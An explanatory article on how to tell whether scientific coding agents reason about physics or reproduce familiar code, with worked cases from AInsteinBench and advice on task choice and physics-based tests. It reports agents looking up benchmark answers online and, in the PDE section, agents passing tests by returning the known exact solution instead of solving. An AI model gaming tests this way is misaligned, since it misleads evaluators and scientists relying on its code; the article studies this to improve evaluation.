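# Testing whether scientific coding agents reason about the physics or match familiar code

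## What a passing test leaves open

A scientific coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code to complete a task in scientific software, such as a program that simulates molecules, fluids or black holes. Researchers compare these agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a common scoring rule. Scoring is mechanical and depends on whether the agent's code passes the tests for each task. It is much harder to tell how the agent arrived at passing code, because different processes can produce identical code. The agent may have used the physics to decide what the program had to do, which some benchmark authors call "domain-aware reasoning", or it may have written the code because the task resembled code in its training data.

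### How an agent takes the test

Most tasks start from a repository, which holds a software project's source files, tests, documentation and change history. Developers propose a change through a pull request, a set of edits with a written explanation. The project's maintainers review it and merge it if they accept it. Pull requests are convenient for benchmark makers because each one comes with the faulty code, the working code and a description of the difference. The merged code usually becomes the reference solution, the accepted answer for the task.

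The benchmark makers put a snapshot of the repository from just before the fix in a container, an isolated environment with the right version of every library. The agent receives the snapshot, a task description and a command line. It searches the files, runs the program to reproduce the fault, edits the code, runs it again and reads the errors, repeating this until it submits a patch.

*SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contains 119 tasks of this kind, built from 98 repositories. In one, the agent must reconcile two descriptions of the same crystal without changing its energy. The code in a task averages about 80,600 lines, and the reference solution adds about 118. Xu and colleagues remove the version history, where an agent might find the fix. They give the agent some public tests for debugging and keep others hidden until it has submitted its patch. An agent solves a task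 only if its code passes every hidden test, and its Pass@1 is the share of tasks it solves in a single attempt.

The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 running in the Claude Code tool, averaged 96.64% on the public tests and 75.11% on the hidden tests, which it could not see, a gap of more than 20 points. Xu and colleagues set the public score beside the agent's Pass@1 of 47.90%, or 57 tasks. That comparison is less fair because Pass@1 is all or nothing, while the public score is an average over tests.

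Xu and colleagues also read the failed attempts and sorted them by cause. They attributed 11 failures by Claude Opus 5 to repairs that handled the observed case but did not apply the same scientific principle to other conditions. They did not sort the successes this way, so the 57 passes could have quite different causes.

### One repair and four explanations

One example of the problem is a repair to OpenMM, a program that simulates the motion of molecules. *AInsteinBench* (Duston, Xin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of tasks from scientific repositories, describes how an agent made the repair.

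OpenMM simulates a small box of molecules and repeats the box endlessly in every direction, so that the sample has no walls. Each electric charge then interacts with infinitely many copies of the others. A solver, which is a routine that computes a numerical solution to an equation, adds up those interactions. This solver, Particle Mesh Ewald, splits the sum into a short-range part that it computes pair by pair and a smooth long-range part that it computes on a grid. A setting called alpha determines where the split falls. Because alpha only affects how the sum is calculated, the total energy must be the same whichever value the user picks. A quantity or relation that correct physics keeps fixed, like this one, is called an invariant.

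For two of OpenMM's force models the invariant failed whenever the box carried a net charge. An endlessly repeated net charge would have infinite energy, so the method assumes a uniform background of opposite charge, the "neutralizing plasma". The code left out the background's contribution to the energy:

E = −Q² / (8 ε₀ V α²)

Here Q is the total charge, V the volume of the box and ε₀ the electric constant. This term cancels the alpha dependence in the rest of the sum, so without it the total changes with alpha. The agent put a single charged particle in a box, computed its energy at alpha values of 3 and 4, and found a difference of about 1.3 kilojoules per mole. Adding the term reduced the difference to about 0.001. A finer grid and tighter tolerances reduced it to 0.00002, which suggests that the remainder was numerical error and not missing physics.

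Duston and colleagues cite that last check as domain-aware reasoning. At least four explanations fit the repair as a whole.

The agent may have recalled the specific solution. OpenMM's merged pull requests are public, and a model trained after the merge could have seen this one. An agent with internet access could also look it up. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, inspected the logs of agents on several benchmarks and found some looking up the benchmark's answers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, instead of solving the task, which the score alone would not have revealed.

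An agent that passes the test may have matched a familiar template. The background correction is a textbook part of the Ewald method, so a model trained on other simulation codes that include it can reproduce it with OpenMM's variable names, even if nothing in the model represents why the term belongs there.

The agent may have followed information in the pull request. Its text named the neutralizing plasma as the missing correction and stated that the energy should stay consistent when alpha changes, so the agent had both the diagnosis and the invariant before it opened a file.

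The agent may instead have reasoned from the physics that, because the result cannot depend on alpha, a term that should cancel alpha's effect must be missing. It could then have worked out the form of that term from the way the solver splits the sum. The check with the finer grid is the best evidence for this, because the pull request did not mention it. But refining a grid to see whether an error shrinks is standard in numerical work, so the agent could have learned that as a template too.

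The four explanations can also mix within one repair. An agent might take the name of the missing term from the pull request, recall its formula and work out the units from the surrounding code. An evaluator can therefore at best estimate how much of a pass rate each explanation accounts for. All four also apply only if the code is right, and a weak test can pass wrong code. For example, a patch that ignored the user's alpha would give equal energies at alpha values of 3 and 4, so it would pass a test that checked only that they agree.

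Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, make similar distinctions for language models in general. They define memorisation as near-exact reproduction of earlier text, which survives only small changes of wording. Comprehension, as they define it, rests on learned associations and survives paraphrase. They describe reasoning as a search through intermediate steps in which both the next step and the stopping point depend on what the search has found so far. They add that a problem may require reasoning from one model but not from another. A model that has seen three school mathematics problems may have to reason through the fourth, while a model that has seen ten thousand may complete the next one by habit.

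But their definition of reasoning is too generous for coding agents. It counts an agent as reasoning if it tries one sign, then the other, then a factor of two until the test passes, because that is such a search. Domain reasoning also requires that the physics guide the search.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations predict the same result on the original task but different results on altered versions of it. A surface change alters names, comments, layout or wording, but not the physics or the program's behaviour. For OpenMM, an evaluator might rename alpha throughout and reword the pull request. A physics change alters an equation, law, boundary condition or regime, so that the correct answer changes while the code looks much the same. For example, the evaluator might let the box repeat in two directions instead of three, and then the formula above no longer holds.

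| Explanation of the pass | The surface changes | The physics changes | The task is new | Scientific information is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of the specific solution | Pass rate falls once the changes hide which task it is | Agent submits the old answer and fails | Recall gives no help | Little effect while the task stays recognisable |
| Match to a familiar template | Mostly holds; may dip when conventional names disappear | Agent writes the usual form and fails, unless the altered case has a template of its own | Passes where a common template fits, fails elsewhere | Small drop if the code and symptoms still suggest the template |
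| Following supplied information | Holds | Passes if the text or nearby code spells out the consequence, fails if not | Passes as long as someone supplies the key information | Sharp drop |
| Domain reasoning | Holds | Passes with the new answer | Holds, and declines as the science gets harder | Holds where the agent can derive what is missing; drops where it needs an underivable fact, such as a convention |

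Surface changes mainly detect recall. An agent that keeps its pass rate after a thorough renaming could still be matching templates or following the prompt. New tasks rule out recall of the specific solution, but an agent could still solve a very ordinary new task with a familiar template. The most informative tests change the physics and give little scientific help, because only an agent that reasons about the domain would be expected to succeed consistently under those conditions.

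That combination is awkward to build. An evaluator who changes the physics has to say so somewhere, or the task has no definite answer, but a fuller explanation in the task description makes it easier to pass by following the text. Xu and colleagues handle a related problem by dividing the scientific material in two. Every version of a task keeps the definitions and constraints it needs to be well posed. A second version omits the auxiliary material (principles, equations, expected properties, diagnoses and suggested repairs). They could make this division for 91 of their 119 tasks. In the OpenMM case, the second version would have to state that the box carries a net charge but could omit the name of the missing term.

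### Construct validity and shortcut learning

Psychologists faced this problem long before computer scientists did. Nobody can directly observe a trait such as personality, which psychologists call a construct, so a test of it needs a separate argument that its scores track the trait. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. An agent's reasoning about electrostatics is also a construct, while whether its patch passes a given set of tests is close to a plain observation.

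Several kinds of evidence can support the argument. The tasks should cover the important parts of the construct (content validity). Scores should correlate with scores on other tests of the same construct (convergent validity) and correlate less with scores on tests of other constructs (discriminant validity). Discriminant validity is the most pressing for scientific coding, because if an agent's score on physics repairs merely follows its score on ordinary software repairs, the benchmark may be measuring general programming skill.

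Benchmark makers often give no evidence of construct validity, meaning that a test measures what it is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found such evidence for 53.4% of them. Most of the benchmarks defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned something whose meaning researchers dispute. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because reviewers agreed only moderately on a double-checked sample. In a worked example, Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, broadly valid as a measure of performance on school mathematics but less clearly valid as a measure of "logical reasoning".

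In *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (2026), Berndt, Ralph and colleagues examined nine coding benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had used to report on recent models. Eight gave enough information to analyse, but only two of those explicitly stated what ability they were meant to measure. The researchers had to infer it from the tasks for the other six. Seven of the eight reported pass rates. Berndt and colleagues say these findings do not make any of the benchmarks invalid. Still, readers have little basis for judging a claim about ability that rests on such a score. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as though they were the capability itself.

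A system can score well on a test without having the ability being tested if it has learned a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on a standard benchmark but fails under more demanding conditions. Animals use shortcuts too. The paper describes rats that navigated a maze by the smell of its paint, though they had seemed to be using subtle differences in colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision.

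In a toy experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. It could have done so by judging shape, counting white pixels (the moons were smaller), or using location, and testing it on more pictures of the same kind could not have shown which. When the researchers moved the shapes to other corners, accuracy fell to chance, so the network had been using location.

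A benchmark of ordinary pull requests has the same problem as the first test pictures that Geirhos and colleagues used. Its tasks and the agent's training data both resemble public code, so an agent can do well through recall, templates or domain reasoning. Adding another hundred similar tasks makes the estimated pass rate more precise but doesn't help distinguish between these explanations. The comparison is imperfect because Geirhos and colleagues knew exactly what their network had trained on and could shift the test away from it, whereas evaluators of commercial models usually cannot see the training data.

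Geirhos and colleagues, adapting the psychologist Lloyd Morgan's advice about animals, also propose that researchers should not credit a system with a high-level ability if a shortcut would adequately explain the result. This rule is a sensible default that puts the burden of proof on whoever claims reasoning, but it is not itself evidence. A low-level explanation for a particular pass can also be wrong, and it has to fit the results on the same altered tasks.

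### Is there a distinction to test?

Some researchers doubt that "reasoning" and "pattern matching" are alternatives. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short scenarios about everyday events. If the soup is on the stove and Ali turns the stove on, the soup gets warmer, and both people and models answered correctly. If the soup is on the table instead, it gets colder, but both often got this wrong. People's average score was 71%. The researchers gave a second group another try at the questions they had missed, and participants tended to repeat their mistakes, which is evidence against carelessness as the cause.

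The researchers then interfered with individual neurons in the models. Neurons that responded to the specific content of a scenario did more to make the models' answers resemble people's than neurons that responded to its abstract structure. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that everyday causal reasoning relies heavily on pattern matching in both people and models. The finding may hold less well for the strongest systems. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90% and 87%, well above the human average, and their answers resembled people's less. Surfing Complexity's *Pattern machines that we don't understand* (2025) summarises the work of the psychologist Gary Klein, who found that experts in fields such as firefighting and aviation decide by matching patterns, so human expertise offers no clean contrast either.

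Pattern matching can also produce surprisingly accurate results. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, replaced most of the content words in a same-day sports report with nonsense and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to translate it. The model recovered 88 receptions for 884 yards from "dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs", but it named the wrong teams and rendered "relative mediocrity" as "steady growth". They take such results to show that pattern matching is an ingredient of intelligence and not a substitute for it. Such errors matter more in a physics code, where a routine with the right overall structure but a reversed sign computes the wrong energy.

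A second version of the doubt comes from philosophy. Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. By analogy, a model with a template for every piece of physics code would behave just like one that understood physics. *Representation in large language models* (2025) counters that a multiplication table that runs to 12 × 12 cannot supply 13 × 12. Any finite table leaves out some cases, and testers can look for them. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, therefore treat Blockhead as a null hypothesis, to keep or reject on the evidence.

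*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) accepts much of the objection that models only match patterns. It argues that if patterns at any level of abstraction count, nearly everything a language model does is pattern matching, and the useful question is which kinds of pattern it has learned. The paper sees no sharp boundary between concrete and abstract patterns, but its experiment separates them by making familiar text the wrong answer. Five models received descriptions of invented languages whose rules run against ordinary usage, with no examples, and each model produced 50 outputs per rule. Performance was uneven, but every rule was clearly followed by at least one model. The paper concludes that some abstraction exists, but it does not claim that the models reason.

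*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) defines pattern matching as generalisation within the "coverage" of the examples a model has seen, meaning the inputs it can reach by swapping parts that behaved identically in those examples. In its controlled experiments, success depended on how many training examples showed that the parts were interchangeable. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) reports that language models can fall at different points between statistical pattern recognition and step-by-step reasoning, depending on the structure of their training data.

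Tests can measure how far an agent's performance extends beyond familiar cases, which is a matter of degree. The OpenMM repair could anchor a series of tests, each less familiar than the last. The first is the same repair with new variable names. In the second, another force model lacks the same correction. The third uses a box that repeats in only two directions, and the fourth uses an invented force law with its own splitting parameter and no published correction. An agent that succeeds only on the first is probably recalling familiar code. Solving the fourth without being given the answer requires using the fact that results cannot depend on the splitting parameter. Even if this is called a very abstract template, it is domain reasoning, which means using physical structure in cases not seen before.

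Such a series shows the range of tasks an agent can handle, but not the mechanism it uses. Studdiford and Lupyan grant that uneven performance can hide a real abstract competence, and that consistent performance can come from content-sensitive mechanisms. A physicist deciding whether to trust a patch mostly needs to know the range. The harder practical problem is estimating how familiar a task is to the model. Without access to the training data, an evaluator has to rely on indirect signs, such as when the fix appeared, how common similar code is and how much of the solution the model can recite unprompted.

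## Choosing tasks that need the science

Evaluators usually cannot measure how familiar a task is to a model, but they can choose the tasks and decide how much each description reveals. A task needs the science if a competent programmer from outside the field would probably get it wrong, even with the code and the description. Taking tasks from scientific software does not guarantee this, because plenty of the work on a physics program concerns file formats, installation scripts and error messages.

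### How AInsteinBench picked its tasks

*AInsteinBench*, the source of the OpenMM repair, has 244 tasks from six scientific codebases. The codebases are OpenMM, PySCF (quantum chemistry), Qiskit (quantum computing), RDKit (molecular structures), AMReX (fluid and other grid simulations) and the Einstein Toolkit (black holes and other problems in general relativity). The researchers looked for projects that scientists already rely on, with active maintainers and tests that run without outside data.

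Most of the tasks come from pull requests. The researchers kept a pull request only if it fixed a clearly defined scientific or numerical bug, included test changes that exposed the bug, and had the maintainers' approval. They then rebuilt the software environment from the time of the pull request and confirmed that the tests failed before the fix and passed after it. For pull requests that added a feature, they listed the names and inputs of any new functions that the tests call, since an agent would be unlikely to guess them.

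Evaluators can also remove working code and have the agent write it again. In the Einstein Toolkit, whose modules are called "thorns", the researchers delete one source file from a thorn and leave the rest in place. The agent passes if simulations that use its new file reproduce stored reference data. With this method, an evaluator can pick a file that contains the physics without waiting for someone to report a bug in it. The drawback is that the original file is public, and the neighbouring files may show how to write it.

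Ten experts with PhDs in the relevant fields then reviewed the candidates. They dropped purely engineering changes and those with descriptions too vague to show what correct behaviour would be. Requiring a clear description is reasonable, because an agent cannot fix a fault that nobody has defined. But this rule favours pull requests with detailed explanations, which are the most likely to contain the diagnosis of the fault.

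Searching for scientific vocabulary takes less work. *SciCodePile* (Sun, Fan and colleagues, 2026) scored functions by how closely a list of science keywords matched the code and the project's README file, then turned top-ranked functions into 200 tasks. It used only self-contained Python functions and replaced outside libraries with simple stand-ins so that the tests would run reliably. The best model passed 12.30% of the tasks at the first attempt, but a low pass rate does not show that the science was the obstacle. For example, a function that reads protein files may contain many biological terms but require almost no knowledge of biology.

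In *Benchmarking LLM Abilities on Postdoc-Level Natural Science Problems*, Avanesyan, Boldyrev and colleagues (2026) set their criteria for problems before anyone wrote a solution. Each of the 12 problems had to have a known solution method and require several non-trivial steps. They also measured how well a submission without domain knowledge does on each problem, which is the most direct check that a task needs the science. After the first runs, they split one neuroscience task into three because a high score on one kind of inference could hide a failure on another.

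### Rating the science and the engineering

The *AInsteinBench* experts gave each task two ratings from 1 to 5, one for scientific depth and one for engineering. A scientific depth of 1 means a non-expert could finish the task by following instructions or existing code. A 3 means the task requires an advanced undergraduate's understanding of, for example, assumptions and boundary conditions, and a 5 means it requires research-level expertise. The engineering scale runs from changing a parameter to coordinated work across many files.

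Separate ratings are a good idea, but the researchers averaged them before reporting results. Tasks with an average of up to 2.33 count as easy, those up to 3.66 as medium and the rest as hard. A task with a depth of 5 and an engineering difficulty of 1 averages 3, and so does a task with the ratings reversed. Both count as medium, so a task that needs research-level physics but only a trivial edit can never be classified as hard.

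In one PySCF task, a calculation on a diamond crystal would not converge. The reference solution flips a single sign in the phase factor, which describes how an electron's wave changes from one cell of the crystal to the next. An agent sorted the electron energies instead, which left the phase wrong.

So the difficulty tiers cannot separate scientific difficulty from engineering difficulty. Comparing shallow and deep tasks with the same engineering rating would come closer to doing so. The experts had also seen sample agent runs before rating the tasks, so their ratings may partly reflect which tasks were hard for agents. Collecting the ratings before running any agents would be safer.

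### Scores so far

When the benchmark came out in December 2025, the best model was Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 44.0% of the tasks: 59.3% of the easy ones, 38.8% of the medium ones and 30.2% of the hard ones. Gemini 3 Pro came close overall, at 42.8%, but solved only 17.0% of the hard tasks. The hard-task percentages would fit a tier of 53 tasks, which would mean Claude solved 16 and Gemini solved 9.

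Scores also varied by field. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 67.6% of the Qiskit tasks and 19.6% of the RDKit tasks. The researchers attribute the low RDKit scores to the need to reason about molecules in three dimensions. They attribute the low AMReX scores to engineering, since a typical fix involves five essential files. A lower score in one field therefore doesn't necessarily indicate weaker scientific reasoning.

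ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) reports later scores of 47.7% for the company's own Seed2.0 Pro and 41.3% for GPT-5.2. Newer models have replaced all of these models, so the scores do not show what agents can do now.

The model card describes Seed2.0 Pro's results on this and other science benchmarks as "signs of robust hypothesis-driven reasoning", but the scores alone cannot show that. ByteDance Seed also helped to create the benchmark and says it uses its evaluation suite to guide development, so the benchmark may have influenced the model.

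One comparison in the card bears on whether the benchmark measures more than programming skill. Of five large models, Seed2.0 Pro ranks first on *AInsteinBench* but fourth on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of mostly ordinary software repairs. If both scores depended only on general repair skill, we would expect the rankings to be closer. However, all five models score between 76.2% and 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a range too narrow for their order to mean much.

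*AInsteinBench* reports no test for contamination. The merged fixes were already public, and the benchmark's task data is now on Hugging Face, where it could enter the training data of later models. The published scores don't show how many passes come from recall.

### What the failures have in common

The researchers sort the failures they examined into five types: the agent got a mathematical detail wrong, broke a conservation law, misjudged three-dimensional geometry, misapplied a scientific convention, or lacked a piece of scientific knowledge. They don't say how common each type is.

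In one PySCF task, an agent's code broke a conservation law. The program was handling "smearing", which spreads electrons over energy levels in fractional amounts. Each level in this method holds a pair of electrons, so the program counts the pairs and then doubles the result. For a molecule with 15 electrons, the agent's code rounded 7.5 pairs up to 8 and doubled that, giving the molecule 16 electrons.

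With an even number of electrons, the rounding has no effect and the code is correct. The task is a good one because the usual habit of counting whole pairs gives code that fails only when the number is odd, which is the case where the physics matters.

In a similar OpenMM task, the agent had to surround a molecule with water in a box with slanted sides, leaving a minimum distance between the molecule and its repeated copies. It measured the molecule along the three axes, which is enough for a cube but can make a slanted box too small. The molecule would then interact with its own copy, and the simulation would run without an error message.

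A task on an advanced subject can still be easy to solve by following a template. Another PySCF task was to write functions that compute how up to four electrons are correlated. The required names, `make_rdm1234` and `make_rdm1234s`, continued a series of functions already in the file, and an existing routine did the heavy calculation. The agent succeeded by following the same pattern. *AInsteinBench* acknowledges that the names and inputs effectively pointed to the correct file and helper routines.

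### The OpenMM charge correction

The OpenMM repair looks like a task that needs the physics, because an agent could derive the missing term. In the Ewald method, the short-range part of the electric interaction 1/r is erfc(αr)/r, where erfc falls quickly from 1 towards 0. The grid calculation for the smooth part leaves out the average of the smooth part, so the missing term is the short-range interaction with the neutralising background.

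The background has a charge density of −Q/V, and adding up erfc(αr)/r over all space gives π/α². With k = 1/(4πε₀), the derivation has three steps:

- Charges with the background: −kπQ²/(Vα²)
- Background with itself: +kπQ²/(2Vα²)
- Total: E = −kπQ²/(2Vα²) = −Q²/(8ε₀Vα²)

The size of the error follows from this formula. In OpenMM's units, 1/ε₀ is about 1,746 kJ·nm per mole for unit charges. For one unit charge in a cube 2 nm on a side, V is 8 nm³ and Q²/(8ε₀V) is 1,746/64, or about 27.3. The correction at each value of α, in units of 1/nm, is then:

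- α = 3: E = −27.3/9 = −3.03 kJ/mol
- α = 4: E = −27.3/16 = −1.70 kJ/mol

Without the correction, the two energies differ by 1.33 kJ/mol, close to the 1.3 the agent measured. The published case does not state the box size. The gap shrinks as the box grows, to 0.39 kJ/mol for a 3 nm cube, so the match suggests a box roughly 2 nm wide.

An agent could have reasoned this way but had little need to, because the pull request supplied the diagnosis and the invariant. It also named the two affected force models, AMOEBA and HIPPO. *AInsteinBench* nevertheless says the model "hypothesized" the missing term. The model still had to supply the formula, convert it to OpenMM's units and find the right place for it in the code.

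An evaluator could give the same task with less help:

| Description | What the agent must work out |
|---|---|
| Original: names the missing term and says that α must not affect the energy | The formula, the units and where the code belongs |
| Symptom: a charged box has different energies at α = 3 and α = 4 | The same, plus the cause |
| Goal: compute the energy of a charged box with a uniform neutralising background | The same, plus the fact that the energy wrongly depends on α |

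The goal-only version still mentions the background, which is a strong hint. This hint is difficult to leave out, because the result would still be independent of α if a constant were added to every energy. If the hidden tests compare absolute energies, every version of the task has to specify the convention that fixes this constant.

A Qiskit bug report is a more natural example of a description that gives only the symptom. A user reported that a quantum circuit came out with the wrong overall phase, and included code to reproduce the problem. The error occurs because the program converts each operation to a rotation, and two operations that differ by a factor of −1 become the same rotation. The user did not mention this cause and wrongly gave the expected phase as π. *AInsteinBench* prints the correct value, −π/4, beside it.

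### The Misner wormhole

An error in the supplied material had a larger effect in an Einstein Toolkit task. The researchers deleted a file that sets up a wormhole described by the physicist Charles Misner in 1960, in which two massive objects are joined through their "throats". All the geometry is in one quantity, ψ, which says how much to stretch ordinary flat space at each point. It is a sum over image sources, much like the mirror charges that physicists use in electrostatics. The thorn's documentation prints the sum as:

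ψ = Σ 1/sinh(μ₀n) · 1/√(x² + y² + (z + coth(μ₀n))²)

The correct formula has an absolute value around sinh:

ψ = Σ 1/|sinh(μ₀n)| · 1/√(x² + y² + (z + coth(μ₀n))²)

In both, n runs over the integers, and μ₀ controls the shape of the wormhole. Since sinh is negative when n is negative, the printed version gives half the sources a negative mass.

The model's code did the same. It looped over negative and positive n, used 1/sinh without the absolute value, and skipped n = 0, where the formula appears to divide by zero. Each source at n then partly cancels the one at −n instead of adding to it. At the centre they cancel completely, so with the thorn's default μ₀ of 1.2, the model's method gives ψ = 0 there when it should be about 2.62.

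In the benchmark's test, the largest value of one component of the geometry was 2.26 instead of 80.18. The results matched the reference after the researchers changed two lines, starting the sum at 1 to account for n = 0 and adding the absolute value.

The missing absolute value follows the printed formula exactly, so the documentation is the likeliest source of that error, although the published case does not trace it. The treatment of n = 0 was the model's own mistake, because the documentation includes that term without giving its value. A little algebra would have exposed both. Moving sinh inside the square root turns each term into:

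1/√(sinh²(μ₀n)(x² + y²) + (z sinh(μ₀n) + cosh(μ₀n))²)

This is positive for every n and equals 1 at n = 0. The physics gives the same value there. Space must be flat far from the wormhole, so ψ must approach 1 at large distances, where all the other terms go to zero.

*AInsteinBench* presents the case as a gap between coding ability and domain expertise. That description is fair for the n = 0 term but less fair for the absolute value, because a careful programmer who trusted the documentation would have made the same mistake. The paper's conclusion lists the case among its "successful trajectories", though the code worked only after the researchers corrected it.

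The case provides some evidence against recall. The documentation is dated April 2002, so the model may well have seen the original file in training. That file avoids both errors by adding the sources in pairs, which the model's code did not do.

A wrong formula in the documentation can make a useful test, because an agent has to check the physics to reject it. But the task must state that the documentation may contain errors and which physical conditions take priority, because otherwise it penalises agents for following instructions.

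### Rules for choosing tasks and removing hints

*NatureBench* (2026) has 90 tasks drawn from papers in Nature-family journals. Agents try to match or beat the published results without seeing the published method. The benchmark gives them a file only if it is needed to define the task regardless of the method they use, so they get raw data, for example, but not intermediate results from the paper's own algorithm. The same rule can be used to decide which sentences belong in a task description.

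However, removing the method does not stop agents from using templates. In 45.5% of the valid successes on *NatureBench*, the agent had turned the scientific problem into the familiar one of training a model on labelled examples. Evaluators therefore have to select tasks carefully as well as remove hints.

For selecting tasks, the cases above suggest these rules:

- Write down which line of code or numerical result would be wrong if the solver ignored the science. If there isn't one, drop the task.
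- Prefer tasks where the usual code runs and gives a plausible but wrong answer, as with the odd number of electrons.
- Search the repository for the answer. Another force model may already contain the missing term, and a neighbouring function may need only a small extension.
- Rate scientific depth by what the solution requires beyond the surrounding code, and report it separately from engineering difficulty.

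For removing hints:

- Delete the diagnosis, the name of the missing term, the formula and any suggested repair. Keep the symptom if the agent needs it to know what to fix.
- Keep units, sign conventions and anything else that the agent cannot derive but the tests assume.
- Look for hints outside the description, including in function names, comments, documentation and any tests the agent can see.
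- Derive every remaining formula independently, and correct it or record the error.
- Give the shortened description to two experts who have not seen the fix. If they disagree about what the correct result would be, restore some of the missing information.

Even a well-chosen set of tasks needs maintenance. Terminal-Bench, which runs a regularly updated benchmark of scientific tasks, plans to retire tasks that agents have saturated or that turn out to be underspecified.

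## Writing tests that check the physics

Even a task that requires scientific reasoning is a poor measure of it if code that gets the science wrong can pass the tests. Many tests check only that a program runs without an error or matches one stored result. Running without an error shows that the syntax and settings are acceptable, but the program can still be solving the wrong equation. Matching a stored result shows only that the program is right for one set of inputs.

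### A heat solver that ignores its input

Suppose the task is to simulate heat spreading along a rod of length 1 whose ends stay at temperature zero. The temperature u follows the heat equation:

∂u/∂t = D ∂²u/∂x²

D, the diffusivity, sets how fast the heat spreads. If the starting temperature is sin(πx), a single hump, the hump keeps its shape and shrinks:

u(x, t) = e^(−Dπ²t) sin(πx)

At t = 1 its height is:

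- D = 0.1: e^(−0.987) = 0.373
- D = 0.2: e^(−1.974) = 0.139

Suppose a program accepts D as an argument but ignores it and always uses a diffusivity of 0.1. The program passes a test that compares its output with a stored result for D = 0.1. It fails the same test at D = 0.2, where it returns 0.373 instead of 0.139.

Even with the second stored value, the test would still pass a program that has no solver and just evaluates the formula above. That program is right for every D and t, but wrong for any starting temperature other than the one the formula assumes. With D = 0.1, a start of sin(2πx) should shrink to a height of 0.019 by t = 1, but the program would still return 0.373.

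Agents do write programs like this. *Unmasking shortcut solutions of coding agents on partial differential equations* (Linghu and Wang, 2026) presents PDEViBench, a benchmark of 290 tasks, most of which use a manufactured solution. The benchmark maker picks a function, then works out the source term, boundary values and starting state that would make it the exact solution. This gives the evaluator an exact answer to score against, but an agent can recover the function by working backwards from the task data.

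An agent running GPT-5.2 attempted each task five times, and 1,162 of the 1,450 runs passed. Linghu and Wang traced the output of each passing program to the computation that produced it. In 120 runs, the program only evaluated the exact solution. In five more, it ran a solver but returned the exact solution. Counting these 125 runs as failures lowers the success rate from 80.1% to 71.5%. They made up 63 of the 179 passes for the wave equation.

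When a prompt forbade the shortcut, the agent passed 107 of the same 125 runs with a numerical solver, so it could usually solve these equations. Recovering an exact solution from its source term also takes some mathematics, so using the shortcut doesn't prove the agent is ignorant. But passing that way gives no evidence that the agent can solve an equation whose answer nobody knows, which is the usual reason for writing a solver.

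### Checks that come from the physics

An evaluator can add more stored results, but each needs a trusted answer. The evaluator can also test relations that physics requires between inputs and outputs, or between two runs, even when the correct output is unknown.

**Conservation.** If the ends of the rod are insulated, the total heat must stay constant. In the example the ends are held at zero, so heat flows out, and with D = 0.1 the total falls from 0.637 to 0.237 by t = 1. Requiring a constant total would therefore fail correct code. The test should instead check that the heat lost equals the heat that flowed out through the ends, which the evaluator can compute from D and the temperature slope at each end. When the faulty solver is given D = 0.2 and uses 0.1, the rod loses 0.399 units of heat, but the outflow computed from the slopes with D = 0.2 is 0.799.

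A **symmetry** test mirrors the starting temperature left to right and checks that the result is mirrored too. This catches a boundary condition that the code handles correctly at one end and wrongly at the other. In other fields, the equivalent might be rotating a molecule or renumbering its atoms, neither of which can change its energy.

**Scaling.** D and t appear in the solution only as a product, so doubling D must have the same effect as doubling t. The faulty solver gives 0.373 in one case and 0.139 in the other, so the evaluator can tell it is wrong without knowing the correct answer. The equation is also linear, so doubling the starting temperature must double the result.

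**Convergence order.** A solver divides the rod into a grid, and its error should shrink at a known rate as the grid gets finer. For the standard second-order method, halving the spacing should cut the error to a quarter. With D = 0.1 and time steps small enough to ignore, the errors in the height at t = 1 are:

| Grid spacing | Computed height | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3757 | 0.0030 |
| 0.05 | 0.3735 | 0.00076 |
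| 0.025 | 0.3729 | 0.00019 |

A boundary condition applied one grid cell out of place may cause an error of less than 1% on a fine grid, small enough to pass many tests. But that error only halves when the spacing halves, so the convergence check exposes it.

The two faulty heat programs would fare as follows:

| Check | Solver that always uses D = 0.1 | Program that returns the formula |
|---|---|---|
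| Stored result for D = 0.1 | Passes | Passes |
| Stored result for D = 0.2 | Fails | Passes |
| Heat balance with D = 0.2 | Fails | Passes |
| Flipping the start flips the result | Passes | Passes |
| Doubling D matches doubling t | Fails | Passes |
| Doubling the start doubles the result | Passes | Fails |
| Error falls to a quarter, D = 0.2 | Fails; error stays near 0.23 | Fails; error is zero on every grid |

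Only the convergence check catches both, and only because an exact answer is available. Evaluators often have no exact answer and instead check that the results change less and less as the grid gets finer. The first program would pass that check because it does converge, though to the wrong value.

Tests that compare runs with each other therefore work best alongside at least one trusted result. For example, checking the computed energy against the correct value would probably catch an OpenMM patch that ignored alpha.

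### Choosing the inputs and the tolerance

An evaluator who reruns a program on new inputs has to change them enough, and in the right way. Linghu and Wang checked their tests by writing deliberately flawed programs, including one that only rescaled and shifted a stored solution. It passed all 32 tasks when they made the source stronger, changed the boundary value or refined the grid. The first two changes rescale or shift the solution of a linear equation, so the program could reproduce their effects without a solver. It failed all 64 reruns that changed the structure of the problem, for example by moving a corner of the domain or altering how two quantities affect each other.

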